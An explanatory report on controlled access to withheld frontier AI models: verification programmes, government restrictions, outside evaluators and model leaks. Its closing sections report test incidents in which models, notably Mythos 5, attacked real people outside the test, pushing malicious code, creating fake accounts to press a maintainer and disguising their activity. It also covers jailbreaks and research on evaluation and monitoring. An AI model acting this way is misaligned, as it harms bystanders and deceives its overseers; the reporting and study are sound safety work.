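The claim that official early access prevents uncontrolled use depends on somebody monitoring how people use the models. Many businesses ask AI developers not to keep their data, an arrangement called zero data retention. This protects trade secrets and client files but makes misuse harder to investigate.

OpenAI's approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention. Customers who have zero data retention and want to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must set up a system called Private Safety Processing and send their requests from internet addresses on an approved list. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse. It has excluded most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts other companies' models, from the verification programme because Bedrock doesn't yet let people review requests that automated checks have flagged.

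As an exception, organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the verification programme without data retention, if they do so only for internal work. Anthropic is preparing a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will store data on the customer's own systems and run automated checks there. By default, the customer will carry out any human review. That might work well against a thief who has taken over an employee's account, but it would be much weaker if the customer itself were misusing the model.

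### Biology

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers whose work Fable's biology safeguards would otherwise redirect. Approval for cybersecurity work does not cover biology. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, enrolled the first participants around the time of Fable 5.1, and now takes applications for Mythos 5.2. Before then, it had told biologists and chemists that they would have to rely on its Opus models, even as it expanded its free credits for scientists.

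OpenAI also has two levels of access. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the company's mainline models for work such as vaccine development and public health. It directs those seeking the company's most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind, which has a separate application. In its terms for the mainline models, OpenAI asks organisations about their channels for reporting misconduct, their controls against abuse by insiders, and who oversees access. Organisations must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised use, and they bear the cost if a third party sues over misuse of their accounts.

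In biology, access to withheld models is meant to let legitimate research continue. A head start helps less there, because a vaccine or a stockpile of drugs takes much longer to produce than a software patch.

Google has run smaller schemes for specialised systems. In 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, to selected organisations for research. It also opened its AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses and experiments, to research groups through a Trusted Tester Program.

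### Getting the output without the model

Vetting takes time, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will need advanced cybersecurity tools. In August it introduced a way to serve some of them without direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer the model towards a harmful task. A user who receives only a finished product, such as a patch or a security alert, has far fewer ways to misuse the model.

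In Claude Security, a business customer selects some of its code, and Mythos scans it in the background. The customer gets a list of vulnerabilities, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch before anyone applies it. The customer can't ask Mythos to turn a vulnerability into an exploit, and can discuss the fixes further only with models it can already use.

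Other companies can build similar services, and Anthropic's rules depend on how directly their customers can use the model. A security firm may have its own staff use Mythos and send clients a report that the staff have reviewed. It may also sell a defensive tool that customers can't direct and that never shows them the model's raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own instructions to the model.

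This is probably the most promising design for reaching large numbers of people safely, but a report of an unpatched flaw is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and even a suggested patch shows where the flaw is. Anthropic says Claude Security is for code that the customer owns, but anyone can download open-source code and present it as their own project. An attacker would still have to write the exploit, though, and would leave behind a business account as evidence.

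Output-only access also won't meet every legitimate need. A tester who has to show that a break-in is possible needs the exploit itself, so some programmes would still have to offer direct access.

### The US government steps in

Until June 2026, developers chose who could use the models they withheld from the public. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises it for the law firm Skadden. The order told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it more widely. After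 that, the model would go to "trusted partners" chosen in collaboration with the government.

The order made all of this voluntary and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But Levi and colleagues caution that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or seek to become trusted partners themselves.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States" (quoted by RUSI), including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company took both models offline for everyone, three days after their launch, because complying any other way was too complicated.

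The dispute was over a jailbreak in Fable that Amazon had reported to senior officials, according to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Fable and Mythos were the same model, so a serious jailbreak would have mattered a lot. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, found no risks beyond those that other public models already posed. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that many other cybersecurity experts also criticised the government. If Stamos was right, the order kept a useful tool from defenders, while attackers could still do much the same with other public models.

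The suspension ended on 30 June, according to Zapier. Mythos 5 came back more slowly than Fable, at first only for US organisations the government had approved.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June it announced that, at the administration's request, only about 20 government-approved customers could use the model for the time being. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It expected a wider release within weeks, and Sol is now one of its ordinary models. The restriction delayed Sol's wider release, whereas the limits on Mythos have lasted through several versions.

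### The trusted-partner list

The government's role grew in July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models. A White House official replied that it does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true, because the government can influence which companies get access first without formally approving the release.

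The administration completed its testing framework in August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, report that the framework was to exempt cheaper models whose developers publish the weights. This may be reasonable while those models are less capable, but nobody can withdraw them if the exemption turns out to be a mistake.

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place among the trusted partners as one of the most sought-after in corporate America and reports widespread confusion about the programme. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration had still not published the framework by September.

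Anthropic's terms are the clearest sign of the government's current role. The company reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", but its terms for the two lower tiers don't mention government review. The government therefore seems to have a say in the most dangerous permissions, and the developer decides most of the rest.

### Complaints about who gets in

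Critics object first to the secrecy. RUSI contrasts the executive order's classified threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models but sets out their powers in a published law. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that groups on the left and right want the White House to publish its framework, and that large AI companies had seen it while open-source developers had mostly been left out.

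There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the extra scrutiny. The case for keeping the criteria for trusted partners secret is much weaker, because telling hospitals or power companies how to qualify would reveal very little to an attacker.

The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists some of the company's reasons for turning applicants down: the kind of work an organisation does, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, the risk that it will pass capabilities on, and the risk that a government will force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These reasons help an applicant understand a refusal, but they leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. A rejected organisation can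 apply again after seven days, and the terms mention no independent appeals body.

Another complaint concerns the power that selective access gives AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. It points out that selective access lets the companies both limit dangerous capabilities and make money from them. A security firm with Mythos may well find flaws that its competitors miss, so restricting access for safety also affects which firms win business. This power later shifted from the companies to the government, as Constantin (2026) describes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, but it did not become more widely shared.

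The Stimson Center goes further in its critique, arguing that restrictions provide little extra time because openly available models may be only six to nine months behind. It says money and attention would do more good if directed to stronger computer systems and faster patching, but accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Anthropic agrees that patching is urgent and has set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects like Glasswing. That would partly address the complaint about power, but for now the companies and the government still choose who gets access.

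The argument for restrictions is strongest if defenders use those months well. Six months is plenty of time for a large software company to fix a serious flaw, but a rural hospital with old equipment may not have installed the fix by then. Restricting the model for longer would not help the hospital much unless somebody also paid for the upgrade.

Countries outside the United States have a more basic grievance. The June suspension showed them that a decision in Washington could cut off their access to a leading model overnight. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations, even though Glasswing had earlier taken members from more than 15 countries. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House also wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's official testers did, "because they're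 American companies".

Anthropic says it is working with the US government to give more organisations access, both in the US and abroad. But the US government may overrule Anthropic, so allies can't plan their defences around that access. RUSI expects such restrictions to push some countries towards building their own models and others towards open models, which have no verification programme and many of which are Chinese.

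## How do outside researchers and evaluators get access?

Verification programmes let a security team or a biology laboratory use a powerful model for its own work. People who study and test the models need other things from developers, mainly of three kinds.

Credits and free accounts save a researcher money on a model that the public can already buy, but the researcher gets the same answers as any other customer, with the same safeguards. Deeper access lets a safety researcher do things a customer can't, such as turning off a model's safeguards, training it further or inspecting its internal calculations. The researcher can then find out whether a model that refuses a dangerous request could carry it out. Early access lets an external evaluator test a model before release, while a bad result can still change the developer's plans. A good evaluation often needs both early and deeper access.

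In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) argued that developers' decisions about who gets which kind of access were ad hoc and opaque. They wanted each developer to measure how dangerous a model becomes under each kind of access, and to commit in advance to rules for granting and withdrawing access. Programmes that offer credits have now published rules, but the rules leave a lot out.

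### Credits for ordinary models

Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines what happens after a researcher wins this kind of access. It collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and analysed the ten that met its criteria, which included being open to academics and still taking applications. AI developers ran six of the ten.

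Lavinda expected to find hidden conditions, such as paperwork that only a university office could complete, but found just three across all ten programmes. Nine programmes stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access lasted, and seven published no measure of whether recipients had used it or achieved anything with it. In eight or nine, the terms did not make clear that a researcher could begin the planned work without further action by the university. This last figure is uncertain because it includes programmes whose terms were merely unclear, and because two separate AI-assisted readings of the documents classified only five of the ten programmes the same way.

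The study also follows Lavinda's own award, a 25-seat workspace at a US university. The university told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data, and got an automated ticket. Nobody had answered after 18 days, or by the time the paper came out. One case can't show how common such delays are, but the developer could count those seats as awarded while the students were still waiting for permission.

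Researchers who get started can't count on continued support. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI in African languages or settings, and the programmes that had supported them. None of the programmes renewed support automatically, so researchers had to apply again. One project, IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, combined support from five short-term sources.

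As of December 2025, none of the commercial programmes had public rules on what researchers could publish, but that does not mean they forbade criticism. Uhura, another set of tests, evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models using free credits from OpenAI and was published independently, although several team members worked for OpenAI. Still, researchers who will need more credits from a company for its next model have a reason not to embarrass it. The Lacuna Fund, a grant-maker that also supported IrokoBench, shows that clear terms are possible by requiring open data and public results.

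Adan and colleagues rated only two projects as highly independent, and both controlled the design of their tests and either their computing or their funding. The researchers acknowledge that this result partly follows from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to repeat a test. It is more telling that none of the five projects that measured models' abilities reported access to an unreleased model, so their results could only come after the developer had decided to release it.

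### Deeper access for safety research

Safety researchers often want a "helpful-only" model, one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. They may also want to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. According to *Model access for third-parties* (2026), an essay on an online forum, developers have not been very willing to give outsiders versions with weaker safeguards.

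In mid-2026, the essay's author did not think safeguards were slowing safety research, but several readers disagreed. One said cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge issue for their group's work on keeping AI systems under control. Another said Fable refused anything to do with pre-training, even on toy models, though a third reported doing similar work without trouble. The commenters knew of programmes that lift cybersecurity safeguards for approved users, but of none that lift safeguards on AI research.

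Some evaluators get such access by private agreement. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release. A commenter said that Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, did not have access to Fable without the model's restrictions on AI research.

The commenters also argued about whether evaluators should reveal what access they have. One worried that other organisations would pester the developer for the same treatment, which might make the developer less generous. This is a weak reason for secrecy, because a company can easily turn down requests, and nobody can interpret a safety test properly without knowing whether the safeguards were on.

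### How much access does a test need?

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Under the Code, access can meet this standard by following best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" methods. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to match these.

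The levels build on the common distinction between black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests to a model and read its responses. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives a full view.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
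| AL1 (black-box) | Question the model before release, including helpful-only versions; read its written reasoning; turn off its filters | Topics covered in training, the model's standing instructions, how its safeguards work | Best practice |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune the model and see how likely it was to choose each word | Also how the developer ran its own tests | State of the art |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Also what the training data contained, and full internal test reports | More innovative |

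Seeing the probabilities helps because a dangerous answer may be rare. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in every 10,000 attempts. If users made a million attempts after release, they would get that answer about 100 times. But an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 99% chance of never seeing it, and could then conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely that exact answer is.

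AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days for testing, the minimum that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 allows more. AL1 is supposed to reflect existing best practice, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 days. No outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a model whose weights were private.

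The researchers think developers can achieve AL2, but they acknowledge some drawbacks. Staff have to supervise the evaluators, and a long test can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so the public may get a different version from the one evaluators tested. The researchers matched the levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they accept that others may read the Code differently.

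### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both originally called AI Safety Institutes, test models for their governments. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed both among its outside testers and said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

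The two institutes have also had unusually deep access to safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of the filters that block dangerous content, and explained how the safeguards worked and what their known weaknesses were. This lets testers target weak points that someone with an ordinary account would have to find by trial and error.

The US government may now also get early access to some models under the executive order of June 2026, which provides for up to 30 days before wider release. That maximum is about 21 or 22 working days, roughly the minimum the EU Code considers appropriate. Britain's testers may have to wait, since the White House has sought to examine American models first.

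Government bodies are not guaranteed access. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes. Britain helped lead all three, while the United States helped lead the first and did not take part in the third. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In 2025 Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. The published reports don't record Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, though either may have agreed to that division of work.

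### METR inside Anthropic

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the company has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. Evaluators often tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while only the company's staff are using it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test of the final version could not have caught the problem. Apollo adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which an outsider can't learn by questioning the model.

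METR had already tried a broader arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

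*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR's team has six members. Syzov (2026) quotes the main terms in a report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to treat them as colleagues in conversation. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, pre-agreed categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

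Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had rejected that comparison in September, before the terms came out, arguing that METR has too few staff, that its people are too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism, because it stops Anthropic from blocking an unfavourable report. But METR, unlike bank examiners, has no legal right to stay.

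Redactions can also remove important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, a much broader category than those in the October terms. The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers know roughly what was removed, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. In the spring report on four companies, by contrast, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

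### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise in September. A month later, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published, to protect their trade secrets.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation has a defined task and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The agreements also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees.

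*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. They will check whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a narrower project, in which Transluce spends six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

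NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that this looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

A drawback of a defined task is that an assessor who notices something worrying outside it may have no right to follow it up, whereas an employee could at least ask around. Apollo did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. That won't widen its access, but it should stop OpenAI from presenting a narrow check as a general endorsement.

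### Testing without an invitation

Some researchers have no agreement with the developer. They use an ordinary account and try to get past the safeguards, which can break the terms of use. Adan and colleagues note that people who do this risk losing access or facing legal threats.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to people who test models in good faith. A developer would not sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws, and it would not close their accounts because of the testing. Researchers need both promises, since protection from lawsuits does little for someone who can no longer use the model.

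Neither promise has become standard across the industry. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption that would have protected AI researchers from a law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that many of the researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans, which the exemption would not have changed.

Verification programmes now permit some of the same work, but only for people the developer has already approved. Under a safe harbour, a researcher could test first and report afterwards, even if the developer did not want the scrutiny. But an attacker could also claim to be a researcher, so a workable safe harbour would have to depend on what people do, such as whether they report flaws promptly and keep dangerous output private.

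### Should outsiders have the same models as staff?

Outsiders may want access to a model to test it or to do research faster. *Model access for third-parties* is mainly about research. It argues that safety groups, academics and others working on the risks of AI should be able to use the same models as the developers' own staff.

The essay's author expects AI to do a growing share of research, and the public to get models three to six months after the best ones exist inside the companies. If AI progress keeps accelerating, the same delay puts outsiders further and further behind. The essay illustrates this with a scenario from a forecasting model, in which the newest AI at one point makes software research 84 times faster, while AI from three months earlier makes it only nine times faster. Three months later the figures are 1,700 and 84, so the gap has grown from about ninefold to about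 twentyfold. These numbers are speculative, and the author expects them to overstate the gap, because much of what outsiders do will speed up less than software research.

One commenter adds that when safety researchers' work matters most, most of them will probably be working outside the leading company. The METR team at Anthropic has fairly close to employee-level access, but it is there to assess Anthropic's risks. That access doesn't directly help an academic who wants a stronger model for work on a new safety technique.

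The main objection is security. Every additional organisation is another place where someone could misuse a model or steal an account. Charnock and colleagues describe further risks from deeper access. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and white-box access could in extreme cases help someone reconstruct part of the model. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass one developer's secrets to another.

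Supporters of wider access reply that outsiders can use the model without getting a copy. The developer can keep it on its own servers, issue temporary accounts, record what people do and require the most sensitive work to take place on site. A commenter on the essay points out that companies will want protection against untrustworthy employees anyway, and that the same protections would make outside access safer. The commenter thinks that giving access to one outsider for every five employees who have it need not raise the total risk much.

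This is a good answer for a few dozen experienced evaluators, some of whom already handle unreleased models. It is less convincing for the essay's full list of possible recipients, which includes government institutes, grant-makers and groups working on brain uploads, because small organisations may not be able to protect their accounts from a foreign intelligence service. The author allows for this, suggesting that giving access to just three to five organisations might bring most of the benefit.

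However, better security might not be enough for safety groups to get access. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing because they ran important software, and in June the US government based access on nationality. The author therefore doubts that safety groups should spend heavily on security certificates now, since the next obstacle could be unrelated to security.

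## Have the official routes themselves leaked?

Official routes to unreleased AI models have leaked at least four times since 2023. In the first two cases, people shared copies of the model. In the later two, they shared or exploited access to a model that stayed on the developer's servers. A British government test in July 2026 went wrong in a different way, when the model being tested targeted people outside the test.

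### LLaMA and Mistral

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. It reviewed each application and allowed only research use. A week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The weights spread through BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also share pieces of it with each other, so there was no central server to shut down. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, but the weights most likely came from someone Meta had approved.

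Meta's takedown requests removed some links but could not remove the copies on people's own computers. Within about another week, a programmer published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, so the route leaked long before it could have served most of the people who wanted the model.

A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face under another name, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral offered only as a paid service. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had finished the main training the previous September, so the customer had held the copy for at most four months.

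The leaked file was a compressed version of an older model, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy. Tracing the customer did not undo the leak. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, rather than demanding that the file be removed. A developer could not be as relaxed about a leaked model that breaks into computer systems as he was about an old chatbot.

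### Sora

OpenAI kept Sora, its video generator, on its own servers and gave about 300 artists early access. On 26 November 2024, nine months after OpenAI first showed the model, some of the artists set up a public web page that let anyone send requests to Sora through their access. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI was using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity.

OpenAI suspended access for all the testers after about three hours. People who had made videos kept them but could not make more. The damage to OpenAI was small, since it released Sora to paying subscribers two weeks later.

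The artists were who they said they were, so checking their identities would not have prevented the leak. They broke the rules because they resented the terms. The safety-valve claim depends on people with official access being content with it, and these artists were not.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos leak was potentially much more serious, because Anthropic had withheld the model over its ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online chat had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The group collected information about unreleased models. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration.

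The group got in through the systems of an outside company that worked for Anthropic, apparently with some help from a contractor's employee. Anthropic said it was investigating "unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the announcement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Anthropic's statement refers to "a report" of the access, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company first heard of it from journalists. Bloomberg reported that the group was not using the model for cyberattacks, and the group's members said they were curious. That is some reassurance, but a group that had carried out attacks probably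 wouldn't have told a reporter.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a later finding on the cause, when the access ended or what the group did with the model. There is also no public sign that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could stop the leak by closing off access, but outsiders can't tell how quickly it did so.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model if a random chat group could get it. His point about the number of people is reasonable, but his claim about China is a guess with little public evidence to support it.

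### Did a Chinese group get Mythos?

In June the suspicion of Chinese access became part of the dispute over the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter, who said the government issued the order partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the order.

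Even the nature of the suspected access is uncertain. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as use of the jailbreak that Amazon had found in Fable. Fable is a public model, so that would not be a leak from Project Glasswing.

A Glasswing member was another possible route for a leak. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* relays a Wired report that, days before the order, the White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile network, over alleged ties to China. Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom denied the ties. It employed seven people in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, but other companies in its parent group have large Chinese interests. None of this shows that SK Telecom passed on its access.

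FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimated a roughly 20% chance that a China-linked entity had meaningful access to Mythos before the order. This estimate is an informed guess, and it depends largely on whether SK Telecom should count as China-linked.

An offer of Mythos on a Chinese resale site would be weak evidence too, because resellers of American models often supply a different model. German researchers tested 17 such services and found that many swapped in other models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*. A model sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, while the real one scored nearly 84%. To show convincingly that a site had sold Mythos, someone would need to test what the buyer received.

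### When the model itself goes outside the test

An official route can also let a dangerous capability out even if no unauthorised person gets access to the model. This happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had Mythos 5 and other models for testing.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. The task was to find a protected piece of data in a small simulated network. To test the limits of the models' abilities, AISI gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

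In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the task inside the test network and found that one of the machines was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model then looked for a project from which that machine might download software (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It picked one whose developers had nothing to do with the test, submitted malicious code to them, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

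The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. A member of the public opened the malicious code, but suspected what it was and used an isolated system. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect unusual traffic until the morning of 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The runs had no live monitoring designed to catch a model leaving the test. They were also not fully separate from each other, because one model had left public messages and accounts that models in later runs found and used.

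#### What AISI and Anthropic concluded

AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, so it did not describe this as an escape from a sealed environment. It blamed the open connection, its own lack of live monitoring, the model's persistence, and a mistake in the instructions. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the model had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. This mistake can't be the full explanation, because Mythos 5 also went outside the test in runs where it had the right instructions. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary.

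In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model did it. Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The researchers went back to the moment before it submitted the code and added evidence to its summary of its work so far that the maintainer was a real person. They then let it continue, this time with a simulated internet.

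After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They concluded that the evidence supports a diagnosis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model finds bad reasons to treat its plan as acceptable.

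Five of the other six models in this comparison, including Sol, also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would hurt real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, perhaps because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. The simulated internet limits the whole follow-up, because a model that noticed the simulation could have attacked without meaning any harm. The original incident doesn't have that weakness, because it involved real people.

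Anthropic's statements about the incident became more self-critical. In its first, which appears in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this and similar incidents to a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By October, the company called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model had not acted as its developer intended. It also reported that when it replayed the incident with newer models, they began the same attack far less often.

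Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by a different evaluation partner. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a setup error had left one open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it discovered while preparing other records for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no more of similar severity. The missed case shows that the number of known incidents depends heavily on how thoroughly someone searches.

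These cases and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents show a risk that vetting testers can't address. AISI is a trustworthy tester with a good reason to remove the safeguards, and it kept its account secure. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

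### How the number of partners changes the odds

Suppose each partner has a probability p of leaking in a given year, and one partner's leak makes no difference to another's. The chance that a partner doesn't leak is 1 − p. The chance that none of n partners leaks is that number multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

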